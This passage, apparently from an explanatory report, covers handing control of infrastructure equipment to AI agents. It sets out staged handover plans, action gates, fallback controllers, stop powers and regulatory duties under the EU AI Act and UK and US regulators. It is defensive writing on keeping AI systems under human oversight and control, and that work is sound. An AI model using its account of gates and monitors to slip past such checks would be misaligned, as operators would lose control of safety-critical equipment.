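At a waterworks, the fallback controller could keep dosing chlorine by a fixed rule based on water flow. The gate must switch to this simpler controller while the chlorine level is still far enough from its limits for the controller to correct it.

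## How operators hand over control in steps

The gate and the fallback program limit the damage the solar agent can do, but the company still has to decide how much control to give it, and when. The company can hand over control in five steps. At first, the agent makes proposals that nobody applies. It then advises an engineer, and later carries out actions the engineer has approved. After that, it acts alone within narrow limits, which the company eventually widens. The company should write down in advance what the agent has to achieve before each step and what would return it to an earlier one, because staff who are used to the extra solar energy will be reluctant to give it up.

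### A plan for the solar line

| Step | Entry condition | What the company measures | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode, 50 days | Agent and gate have passed the simulated and bench tests | Unsafe proposals, the gate's decisions, errors in predicted voltage | 16 or more unsafe proposals |
| 2. Advice, 20 days | Engineers know the cause of every unsafe proposal | Suggestions that engineers reject, their reasons, extra solar energy | A type of mistake that the tests left out |
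| 3. Approval of each action, 20 days | Engineers have followed up every rejected suggestion | Time per approval, planted mistakes that engineers catch | The gate passes an unsafe limit, even if the engineer stops it |
| 4. Action within narrow limits (40% to 60%), at least 150 days | Emergency stop and fallback program work on the live line | Unsafe actions, recovery times, takeovers by engineers | An unsafe action, or a recovery that takes more than 60 seconds |
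| 5. Wider limits (up to 80%, then 100%) | The record from step 4 meets the pass mark and includes a spring | The same, separately for each range | The same, with a return to the last range that passed |

Shadow mode tests the agent on live data, which may arrive late or not at all, and the agent's mistakes do no harm. But the fixed program still sets the limits, so shadow mode, like the archive test, can't reveal a cycle in which the agent keeps cutting and restoring the output. Engineers also have to calculate the voltage that each proposal would have caused. They can check their calculation by applying it to the limits actually in force and comparing the result with the measured voltage.

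Shadow mode should come before advice, because if an operator acts on a forecast and nothing happens, nobody can be sure that the forecast was right. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes a pilot at a Texas refinery, where software from Honeywell, a maker of control systems, forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms. This gave operators time to respond. The article gives no count of false forecasts. A company that runs such software in shadow mode can count both the correct forecasts and the false ones.

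On the solar line, the advice and approval steps are short because they take so much work. If an engineer needs one minute per decision, 200 decisions a day take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The engineers' reasons for rejecting suggestions are the most useful result, since engineers may know about a closed factory or a faulty switch that is missing from the network records. During the approval step, the company can also test how carefully engineers check by planting unsafe limits, which the system discards even if an engineer approves them.

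For the narrow limits, suppose engineers calculate that 60% is safe for every unit except on a few bright days with very low demand. The agent then has few chances to cause an overvoltage. It could start by controlling three units from 10:00 to 16:00 while an engineer watches, then take over the other units and hours after a month. The 150 days begin when it takes over the rest.

A clean record with limits between 40% and 60% provides little evidence about a limit of 90%. The agent should therefore keep proposing limits up to 100%, while the units apply no more than 60%. Engineers can calculate what the full proposals would have done, so the agent remains in shadow mode for the wider range. The control system has to send the agent the limit that the units applied. Otherwise, the agent could propose 90% and treat the low voltage produced by the 60% limit as evidence that 90% was safe.

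The company should also check that a good system is likely to pass. With a gate that misses 3.1% of unsafe proposals, the agent meets the pass mark but has only a 39% chance of completing 30,000 decisions without a failure. Cutting the miss rate to 1% raises that chance to 74%. The company should improve the gate or choose one of the longer tests.

Shadow mode should start in early April, because the most difficult decisions come on bright, mild days. The 150 days within narrow limits then end in winter, but the company should wait until the following summer to widen the limits, so that the agent has also acted through a spring.

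Returning to an earlier step should be easier than advancing to the next one. After an unsafe action, the units go to 40% automatically, and engineers then look for the cause. If a sensor was broken, they can repair it and let the agent return to the same step. If the agent misjudged the situation, a new version must replace it and start again in the simulator. Someone who isn't responsible for the savings should sign off on each advance.

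### The joint guidance of December 2025

In their guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies ask operators to consider first whether established technology would meet their needs. In their fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its measures of success beforehand, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare.

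Operators should then test the AI system away from the live plant. CISA suggests starting with simple test set-ups, because engineers can repeat these tests quickly, before moving to more realistic ones with hardware in the loop. The system should move to the live plant only after sufficient testing in these set-ups, and testing continues once it is there.

Before the system goes live, operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when its outputs become too inaccurate or unsafe. They need conventional automation or a manual procedure to return to, and instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system. CISA wants these instructions in the plant's existing safety and incident procedures, where staff will look for them in an emergency. Once the system is running, its logs should include the time, inputs and outputs of each decision.

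An operator may also acquire AI without planning to. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. On the solar line, a software update could give the units a new function that adjusts their output by itself. If the agent and the units both responded to the same high voltage, they would cut the output too far. CISA therefore advises operators to demand the following from vendors:

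- details of the AI features in each product, including where the models run and a list of software components
- a warning if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on how the vendor may use the operator's data
- an answer on whether the product can work on site without constant internet access
- agreed conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control

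The solar company should try the switch before it signs the contract, because a unit that stops accepting output limits when its AI is off would be useless in the fallback.

CISA also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system changes the control logic itself, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person can intervene.

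The guidance is voluntary, and operators decide how long the tests run and where to set each threshold. They know the plant but may be impatient to start saving money.

### Deployments and their results

Google's data centres were an early example of a gradual handover. From 2016, an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff applied them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found this took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the system act directly. Every five minutes, it predicted the effects of possible actions, discarded those it had low confidence in, and chose the most efficient of the rest.

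The AI system checked its choice against safety rules the operators had written, and the local control system checked it again against its own rules. If the AI system broke a safety rule, the equipment switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to conventional automation at any time.

Google at first restricted the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency over pre-AI performance grew from 12% to around 30%. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the savings from the AI's earlier recommendations at around 40%. The 30% and 40% figures may have different baselines, so they don't show that direct control saves less. Both come from Google, and neither measures safety.

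Yokogawa took similar steps at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Conventional automation couldn't control two of the column's valves well enough, so operators adjusted them by hand. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, engineers trained a reinforcement-learning controller in a simulator and refined it with the plant's data. Operators first typed in the values it proposed, and later the controller moved the valves itself. The plant kept its separate safety equipment, and operators could stop the AI.

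The controller ran for 35 days in January and February 2022, and the test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and that no problems occurred in almost a year. Even if an outsider confirmed this, the record would be short. By the same calculation as for the solar line, 35 days without a problem show only that problems occur at most once every 12 days on average, at 95% confidence. A full year without a problem would lower that limit to once every four months.

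Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that Yokogawa extended AI control across the plant's gas-treatment unit one part at a time. Yokogawa reports savings in steam and amine, about 5% lower power use, and far fewer manual interventions. Interventions may have fallen because the controllers work well or because operators have stopped correcting them.

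Operators at Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, still review each setting that its AI models recommend. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes the models, which were built from more than a million simulations and are used at plants in Germany and Belgium. In an October 2026 journal paper, Evonik's researchers report that daily steam use in one process fell by an average of 6% after the plant introduced the system in late 2024. This is better documented than most company claims, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Evonik is now working on sending the models' recommendations to the control system automatically.

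Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, aims to have an AI-driven control room. *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, reports a successful trial with Honeywell in live production. It describes benefits such as up to 20% higher efficiency only as potential. Five months later, Honeywell launched a product for such control rooms, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026).

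The UK's National Grid and its partners tested AI software that reduces a data centre's electricity demand when the grid is under stress. T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) reports that the software cut demand by up to 40% during more than 200 simulated grid events without interrupting key computing tasks. In one scenario, demand fell by about 30% within 30 seconds. These are the partners' own results from a trial of several days. The software controlled computers rather than grid equipment.

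Water utilities may eventually provide evidence that doesn't come from vendors' marketing. The Water Research Foundation, which funds studies for utilities, is backing a full-scale test of machine-learning control for wastewater disinfection, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning*. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* describes a 31-month project in which AI will advise operators at two utilities. Both articles announce plans and contain no results.

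None of these accounts includes an independent measurement of how often the AI system made a dangerous mistake. The systems at Google, Yokkaichi and Fadhili are also narrow learned controllers, so their records provide no evidence for giving an LLM agent the same authority.

### Whether a person should approve each action

CISA's advice on active control is hard to reconcile with what some operators want. Google's staff asked for the AI to have direct control because applying its recommendations was too laborious. The solar company would have the same problem if it expanded to 50 lines. At one minute per decision, approvals would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. People are also too slow for some tasks, such as a demand cut that has to take effect within 30 seconds.

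A person may not be able to judge the action either. Staff at Yokkaichi said that a human can't operate both valves at once, and that the AI sometimes makes moves no human would think of. Such moves may save steam, but an operator who has never seen one has little basis for approving it.

On the solar line, an engineer's approval would add little protection once a good gate is in place. If the gate misses 3.1% of unsafe proposals, the engineer would see about 32,000 safe limits for every unsafe one, and few people would still be checking carefully when the unsafe one appeared. The company can follow the intention of CISA's advice by restricting the range in which the agent acts, and keep its engineers for decisions that need judgement. Approval of unusual doses is easier to justify at a waterworks, where a bad dose can't be recalled once the water has reached customers.

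#### Inattention, alarms and lost skills

CISA warns that people who rely on AI may miss safety-related information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. False alarms also distract operators. These warnings are plausible, but CISA provides no measurements of how quickly attention or skill declines.

The 2003 North American blackout is a documented case of misplaced trust in automation, in which operators relied on conventional alarm software that had frozen. In Yokogawa's account of the Yokkaichi plant, operators came to trust the AI gradually. During the first 35 days, nervous operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it. Staff later put its reliability at "100%", which no test could establish. This anecdote from a company's marketing suggests that confidence can grow much faster than the evidence, though it doesn't show that anyone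 became careless.

The phone calls also show that an operator who feels the need to ask permission may stop the system too late. The solar company should tell its engineers that anyone on duty may stop the agent without asking, and should never count a cautious stop against them.

Loss of skill matters most when the fallback depends on people. Staff at Yokkaichi said they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. But in normal operation, experienced operators had adjusted the two valves by hand. The longer the AI runs, the fewer operators will have done this recently. ENEOS Materials says the retirement of experienced staff is a challenge for the industry. The solar line is less vulnerable because its fallback program applies the 40% limit automatically.

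#### Fewer approvals and regular drills

One remedy is to ask for approval less often but on more important matters. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, which presents the view of the software supplier Xylem Vue, proposes that AI systems for water utilities define which critical decisions need human validation. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* describes a similar division of work in grid planning, where AI agents prepare data and run parts of the studies while Duke Energy's engineers direct the work and make the final decisions. Unlike a voltage problem, however, a planning study can wait for an engineer's review.

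The solar engineers could approve the agent's permitted range each morning, any temporary change to the line's layout, and every restart after a stop. Three ten-minute approvals would take half an hour a day instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes, and would leave time to run a power-flow calculation. The engineers would no longer see individual mistakes, so they would depend on the gate and the automatic protection to catch them.

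AZoM quotes a researcher at the US national laboratory PNNL who wants AI tools to sort information for grid operators without overwhelming them. A forecast that arrives 12 minutes before an alarm helps if it replaces several later alarms, but it adds to operators' workload if they have to deal with both the forecast and the alarms.

Drills can maintain manual skills while giving up little of what the AI saves. Suppose a chemical plant with five shift crews has each crew run the process by hand for one eight-hour shift every three months. That is 20 of the year's 1,095 shifts, or less than 2%. If the AI cuts steam use by 40% and the manual shifts use as much steam as they did before the AI was installed, the annual saving falls to about 39.3%. Crews should also practise spotting wrong outputs. CISA suggests training them to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate temperature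 or voltage readings and their own senses.

### Changes that require new tests

Yokogawa's two accounts of the Yokkaichi plant leave its test record unclear. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The other account says a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both may be true if, for example, the old model still worked but the engineers had a better one. But the 35 days before the shutdown are evidence only about the old version, and neither account says how long each version ran on the modified plant.

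The solar company should decide in advance which changes require which tests:

| Change | What may no longer be true | Tests to repeat | Where the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller, new language model or new instructions | The agent's rate of unsafe proposals | Archive, simulated and hostile tests | Shadow mode |
| New gate rules or meters | The share of unsafe proposals that the gate stops | Stored unsafe proposals, including cases with bad data | Shadow mode |
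| Ten new solar units or a new cable | The line model and its predictions | Comparison with measured voltages, then simulation | Narrow limits |
| New software in the solar units | How fast and how exactly they respond | Bench tests of limits and recovery times | Narrow limits |
| Vendor moves the model to other servers | Response times and network isolation | Delays, lost connections, blocked addresses | Shadow mode for a few days |
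| Fewer engineers on duty | The time people need to respond | An unannounced drill | Same step, if the response is still fast enough |

Engineers can sometimes avoid most of this work if the controller is narrow and always gives the same output for the same input. After tidying up the program, for instance, they can replay 30,000 stored decisions and check that every output is identical. An LLM agent's outputs vary from run to run, so a replay can only show whether the rate of unsafe proposals has changed noticeably.

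Frequent updates prevent any one version of the model from building a long record. If the vendor changes the model every month, each version completes only about 6,000 decisions. Even if a version takes no unsafe actions in that month, the company can conclude only that the rate is at most 1 in 2,000 decisions, which is five times the rate it allows. The contract should therefore let the company keep one version for at least a year.

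A new version can run in shadow mode while the old one stays in control. Both receive the same readings, so engineers can concentrate on the decisions where the versions disagree. If they differ in 300 of 10,000 decisions and an engineer spends five minutes on each, the review takes 25 hours. The review won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the new version also has to repeat the simulated tests. The company should keep the old version ready to restore, as the staff at Yokkaichi plan to do with their current model. Switching back works only if the line hasn't changed in the meantime.

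Some controllers are designed to keep learning while they run. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* announces one for water plants that works alongside the existing controls. Such a system can adapt to changes in the plant, but a week after passing a test it may no longer be the version that was tested. CISA recommends both regular updates with new plant data and validation in a simulated environment before deployment. An operator can do both by letting a copy learn from live data, testing it, and releasing it as a numbered version, perhaps twice a year.

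Security updates can't always wait for full testing. If the vendor finds a flaw that would let an intruder send limits to the units, the company should install the patch at once. It can run the line on the fixed 40% program until the bench and simulated tests are complete, and then let the agent resume within narrow limits.

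## What regulators require

The EU's AI law and the sector rules below cover who approves an AI system that controls equipment, what evidence the company must hold, who oversees the system, what the company records and reports, and who can switch the system off. The solar company could therefore pass its own tests and still break the law. It could also comply with tests too weak to reveal much, because none of these rules set a maximum failure rate for the system.

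The EU has a general AI law that explicitly covers critical infrastructure. Britain and the United States leave the matter largely to each industry's regulators, who mostly apply rules that predate learned controllers.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Separate safety laws cover aircraft and trains.

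In the 2024 text, a safety component either performs a safety function or can endanger people or property when it fails. The solar agent fits the second part, because a limit that is too high can ruin a customer's appliances. But an explanatory paragraph of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it but aren't needed for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. The action gate matches that description better than the agent, whose everyday job is to get more solar energy onto the line. The company could argue that only the gate is covered, but treating both as high-risk would be safer, since the gate is there because the agent can make mistakes.

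Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. An operator that buys a finished controller is usually a deployer, which has fewer duties. But an operator that takes a general-purpose language model and uses it for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system. If the solar company builds its agent this way, it can't leave the provider's duties to the model's developer.

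These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law moved the start date for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. AI systems built into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the duties because the technical standards and the bodies that assess conformity weren't ready.

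The Omnibus also changed how the Act fits with other laws. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements under that regulation. It can also limit the Act where a sector's own law already has similar requirements. Different rules may therefore apply to a pump with a built-in learned controller and an AI system that supervises the whole waterworks.

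### Prior approval

No authority has to approve an Annex III infrastructure system before it goes into service. The provider checks its own system against the Act, compiles the technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity. If the solar company is the provider, it sets the test criteria, runs the tests and declares the result itself. The authorities can examine the documentation later.

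Nuclear and aviation regulators review evidence before they give approval. An aircraft maker needs a certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and any machine-learned component must be approved as part of the aircraft. A US reactor operator can make minor changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but needs its approval for a change that would more than minimally raise the chance that safety equipment malfunctions. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decides whether licensed sites may carry out certain activities.

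Electricity regulators generally supervise companies rather than approve individual programs. In the United States, NERC enforces mandatory reliability standards through audits and penalties. Those standards cover the high-voltage grid, generally 100 kilovolts and above, so an American counterpart of the solar company would answer mainly to its state's utility regulator. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, also supervises companies, through licences and industry codes.

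### Evidence of safety

The EU AI Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. These thresholds are a legal form of the pass mark, but the provider chooses them. The system must also withstand errors, faults, and attacks such as corrupted training data. The Act mentions backup plans for errors and faults. If the system keeps learning in service, the provider must prevent the system's outputs from distorting its later learning. Most of the difficult cases in the solar company's test plan could serve as evidence that the system meets these requirements.

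British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the method to the operator. The operator presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to show that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies drafted mock safety cases for AI around three claims. The same claims would work for the solar line:

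| Claim | Evidence the solar company could offer |
|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficiently defined | The voltage band, the hazards, the operating envelope and the tolerated rate |
| The system meets them at first | 30,000 clean decisions, bench tests of recovery times, tests of the gate with bad data |
| The system will still meet them in future | Drift alarms, a list of changes that trigger new tests, a contract that keeps the model version fixed |

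The third claim also applies to conventional software, but it is harder to support for AI because performance depends so heavily on data. ONR warns that a planned upgrade or a gradual shift in the data can undermine earlier evidence. It asks operators to assess what each change affects, rather than repeat every test. An operator that moves an AI system to a different job has to reassess the whole case, because training data that suited the first job may not suit the second.

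ONR also summarises research it commissioned on AI in nuclear plants. The researchers found no suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but they thought operators could still use AI widely in combination with other technology. ONR now sees signs that a suitable system design may allow an adequate safety demonstration in some applications. This supports the solar company's approach of proving that the gate and the disconnection device work, rather than that the agent never errs.

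An operator that buys AI from a contractor remains legally responsible, so it needs enough expertise to judge the contractor's evidence. It can ask for that evidence before signing, when it has the most influence over the contractor. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from the British technology trade association techUK, notes that most infrastructure organisations buy their AI and suggests using procurement as a checkpoint.

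### Human oversight

Under the EU AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must understand its limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk and autonomy, and doesn't require approval of each action.

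The Act therefore seems compatible with an agent acting under supervision, but it is difficult to reconcile with an agent acting unattended. No engineer can reliably respond to an overvoltage on the solar line within the 60 seconds available. The company would have to argue that its engineers oversee the agent by setting its permitted range each morning, watching for drift and stopping it when they have doubts, while automatic protection handles sudden faults. This reading of the Act is reasonable, but no court has tested it.

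American rules also assume that a person is in charge. NERC's standards require certified operators at the control desks that run the high-voltage grid. A long-standing NRC rule allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. Neither rule was written with AI agents in mind. The NRC has been revising its regulations since a presidential order of May 2025, so anyone relying on its rule should check the latest text.

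Ofgem has discussed oversight with companies in its AI Reg Lab, a forum for regulatory and ethical questions. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) describes a February 2026 session with one energy company, its innovation partner and independent experts. A later session covered AI in investment decisions. AMO's *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a trade body's summary of that later session, reports that AI should support human decisions and not replace them. Because this advice concerns investment decisions, it is weak guidance for a controller that acts every few minutes.

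### Whether any regulator accepts unattended control

None of the regulators' documents discussed here approves letting a learned system control equipment unattended. Most deal with systems that advise people or classify data.

ONR's recent project is a good example. It examined two uses of AI, one on welds and one on nuclear waste:

| Task | What the AI does | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
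| Inspecting welds | Sorts X-ray images into "cleared" and "defective" | A radiographer reviews the serious defects and samples the cleared images |
| Filling waste skips | Estimates from video how runny a sludge is | Qualified staff decide how much to put in |
| Sorting waste | Picks out particular items by sight | A separate detector measures their radioactivity |

All of these systems do one narrow task and stop learning once training ends. ONR chose them partly to move from low-autonomy uses towards more ambitious ones, but the systems are still far from a controller that runs a plant.

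The weld inspectors aim to detect 90% of serious defects, at 95% confidence, which takes 29 successes out of 29. The solar company has the same target for its gate. But good manufacturers produce few defective welds, so the developers may struggle to find enough real examples for training and testing.

The waste sorter shows why an independent check has to cover items the AI misses. ONR puts the sorter's detection rate at about 80%, while the current manual process, which includes a radiation check, sends nothing to the wrong place. If the radiation detector measures only the items the AI picks out, it can correct a wrong choice but can't find an item the AI overlooked. To match the manual process, the developers would need another way to find those items.

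Aviation regulators are proceeding in a similar order. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. EASA divides AI into three levels: assistance to people, teamwork between people and AI, and advanced automation. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The NRC's AI plan for 2023 to 2027 includes a level at which machines decide without human intervention, but the NRC uses the levels to prepare its staff for possible applications, not to approve them.

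Learned controllers already run equipment at K-water in South Korea and at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where none of these regulators has jurisdiction. The lack of an approval also isn't a ban, particularly in sectors that don't require prior approval.

The documents suggest that applicants proposing a narrow controller with separate protection would have the best chance of approval. ONR expects an operator that is uncertain about its AI to start with strict controls and remove some once experience shows they are unnecessary. A narrow controller could meet that expectation more easily than an LLM agent whose model changes every month.

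### Logs, incident reports and the power to stop

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is too short for the solar line, because engineers would need to compare the bright days of April with those of the previous April, and the company could have deleted the earlier records by then. The company should keep logs for at least two years, with the safeguards for household data described earlier.

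The provider must also monitor the system after it goes into service and report serious incidents. The deadlines below start when someone becomes aware of the incident or, for NERC, the event. They are outer limits, and under the Act the provider must report as soon as a link to the AI system is established or reasonably likely.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
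| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |
| NERC | A reportable cyber incident | 1 hour |
| NERC | Other major grid events | Normally 24 hours |

A company that has to report within two days won't yet know the cause, since the experts who investigated the Iberian blackout needed almost 11 months. The Act therefore accepts an incomplete first report. Until the provider has informed the authorities, the Act also forbids it to change the system in a way that could hamper the investigation. The solar company should switch to the 40% program and preserve the agent exactly as it was, even if an engineer already has a fix.

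The word "irreversible" may exclude many blackouts, because the power usually comes back. A mistake by an AI agent also isn't a cyber incident if nobody attacked the agent. Regulators may therefore learn of some failures only through ordinary power-cut reports that don't mention AI. techUK recommends adding AI to existing incident reports instead of creating a separate scheme. Adding even one question about whether an AI system issued the equipment's last command would help regulators find patterns.

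Several parties can stop a system. Under the EU AI Act, the people who oversee it must have a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The authorities can order a correction or take the system off the market. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. In Britain, ONR can direct a nuclear site to shut down an operation.

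An order to withdraw the agent could come at any time, so the fallback has to be good enough to run for months. A waterworks, for example, would need enough staff who can still dose chemicals by hand, or a simpler controller kept in working order.

### What taking part in a regulatory sandbox proves

A regulatory sandbox gives a company access to the regulator and sometimes relief from a rule, but it doesn't show that the company's system is safe. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) states that taking part in its 12-month pilot, which Ofgem planned to start in late autumn 2026, doesn't mean that a system complies with the rules or is suitable for deployment. The tests take place away from live systems, so they can't affect customers, but they can't replace a field trial either.

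Despite its name, Ofgem's technical sandbox includes actual tests, with agreed data and success criteria. It is one of four tools that a British counterpart of the solar company could use:

| Ofgem's tool | What happens there | Possible use for the solar line |
|---|---|---|
| AI technical sandbox | Tests in a separate environment | Running the agent through difficult days |
| AI Reg Lab | Discussion of regulatory and ethical questions | Clarifying who answers for a damaged appliance |
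| Energy Regulation Sandbox | Live trials with some flexibility in the rules | A field trial that a rule would otherwise prevent |
| Future Regulation Sandbox (proposed) | Trials of possible new rules | Trying out a rule on automatic output limits |

In its earlier proposal for the technical sandbox, Ofgem (2026) reserved the lead role for licensed companies, market participants and operators of essential services, which can bring in technology firms as partners. Participation is free during the pilot. Many of the 32 organisations that responded wanted the sandbox to test whole working processes, not just the model, and to provide a clear route to real use. Ofgem intends to publish its lessons from the pilot by the end of 2027, so the pilot provides no evidence yet on how well AI controls a grid.

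ONR's sandboxes have consisted of workshops. ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) describes the first, which covered a robotically operated glovebox and the use of AI to assess whether structures are sound. The second ran for seven months, until March 2026, and led to the mock safety cases. It found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, but whether they can meet the safety requirements depends on designs that the companies have yet to complete. ONR (2026) adds that an independent regulatory team will make any future decision. The companies gained a useful understanding of what ONR is likely to ask, but they still have to answer those questions.

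The EU AI Act gives its sandboxes somewhat more legal weight. The authority issues written proof of the activities the provider completed and a report on the results. Other authorities must take both documents into account favourably. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but must still pay for damage it causes others. The participant's system still needs the normal conformity assessment.

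#### Tests on real equipment

A provider can also test an Annex III system in real conditions outside a sandbox. It must submit a plan to the authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. The solar company therefore needs approval to test an unfinished agent on the line, even though it needs none to put the finished one into service.

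The company's handover plan only partly fits these limits. Shadow mode, advice and approval take 90 days, the first three units take about 30, and action within narrow limits takes 150. These stages total about 270 days, so the company would need the extension. The plan then requires the agent to act through a spring before its own limits widen, which pushes the trial past a year. The company would have to complete the conformity assessment first, and claim only the narrow range.

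Two further conditions could be hard to meet. People who take part in a test must give informed consent, and the solar company would have to ask the authority whether every household on the line counts as a participant. If one household refuses, the company can't give it a different voltage from its neighbours. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The solar company can do this easily, but a waterworks would need a holding tank or a gate that checks each dose beforehand.

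### Where the engineering standards fit

Engineering standards are voluntary unless a law, licence or contract makes them compulsory, but regulators can still give them great weight. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one written for the Act and accepted by the Commission, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. British nuclear regulators compare an operator's methods with established good practice and require a convincing reason for any departure.

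Three families of standards matter most for control systems. None was written for learned controllers.

| Standard | What it covers | Place for the AI system | Poor fit with learned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions in any industry | Outside the safety function | Assumes that engineers can specify the required behaviour and trace it through the software |
| IEC 61511 | Safety functions in process plants, such as refineries | In the ordinary control system, separate from the shutdown system | Gives no method for estimating how often a learned controller will demand a shutdown |
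| IEC 62443 | Cybersecurity of industrial control systems | In its own network zone, with restricted connections | Access controls accept a harmful command from an authorised agent |

IEC 61508 requires engineers to specify what a safety function must do and then verify that the software does it. ONR points out that developers can't always fully define an AI system's behaviour in advance, and that without complete requirements, a risk assessment has no clear reference point. Some standard tests are also much less useful for AI. Testers of conventional software check that their tests run every branch of the program, but a neural network may carry out the same operations for every input, so a single test could run all the code and reveal almost nothing about the network's decisions.

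The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on combining AI with functional safety but sets no requirements. Guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, draws heavily on IEC 61508 and adds considerations for AI.

IEC 61511 offers a more practical arrangement, which separates the ordinary control system from the safety system that shuts the plant down. A gas plant can put a learned controller in the ordinary system, as Aramco did at Fadhili, and keep conventional shutdown equipment as a backup. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, the operator may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An AI controller that failed much more often than that would trigger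 the shutdown system more frequently, and engineers would have to recalculate whether that system is reliable enough.

To apply IEC 62443, the solar company could put the agent in one network zone and the units in another, and let only properly formatted output limits pass between them. This would stop an intruder who lacks the right password and an agent that tries to reach other equipment. Like any permission check, it would still let through an unsafe limit sent from the agent's own account, so the company also needs the gate.

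Together, the standards give operators good reason to keep the learned system out of the safety function and certify the equipment around it, but little help if they want the AI itself to count as protection.

### When many operators rely on one supplier

Even a company that follows all these rules tests only its own system. Suppose 50 companies each run one solar line, and each line has an unsafe action once every 50 days on average. If the failures are independent, about one line fails per day on average, and five or more fail on the same day only about once a year. If all the failures come from a fault in a model the companies share, all 50 lines could fail together once every 50 days. Each company would see the same average and meet its pass mark in both cases.

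The fallback can create a similar problem. For example, 2,000 lines might each have one megawatt of solar power running at 90% when the shared model becomes unavailable. If every unit drops to 40%, the grid loses 1,000 megawatts in under a minute, more than in any of the three losses at the start of the Iberian blackout. Testing one line would not reveal this problem, because each line behaves safely on its own. The companies could avoid it by letting their gates keep the last limits for as long as the voltages stay safe, and lowering the output in stages. Spread over 20 minutes, the same loss would be 50 megawatts a minute.

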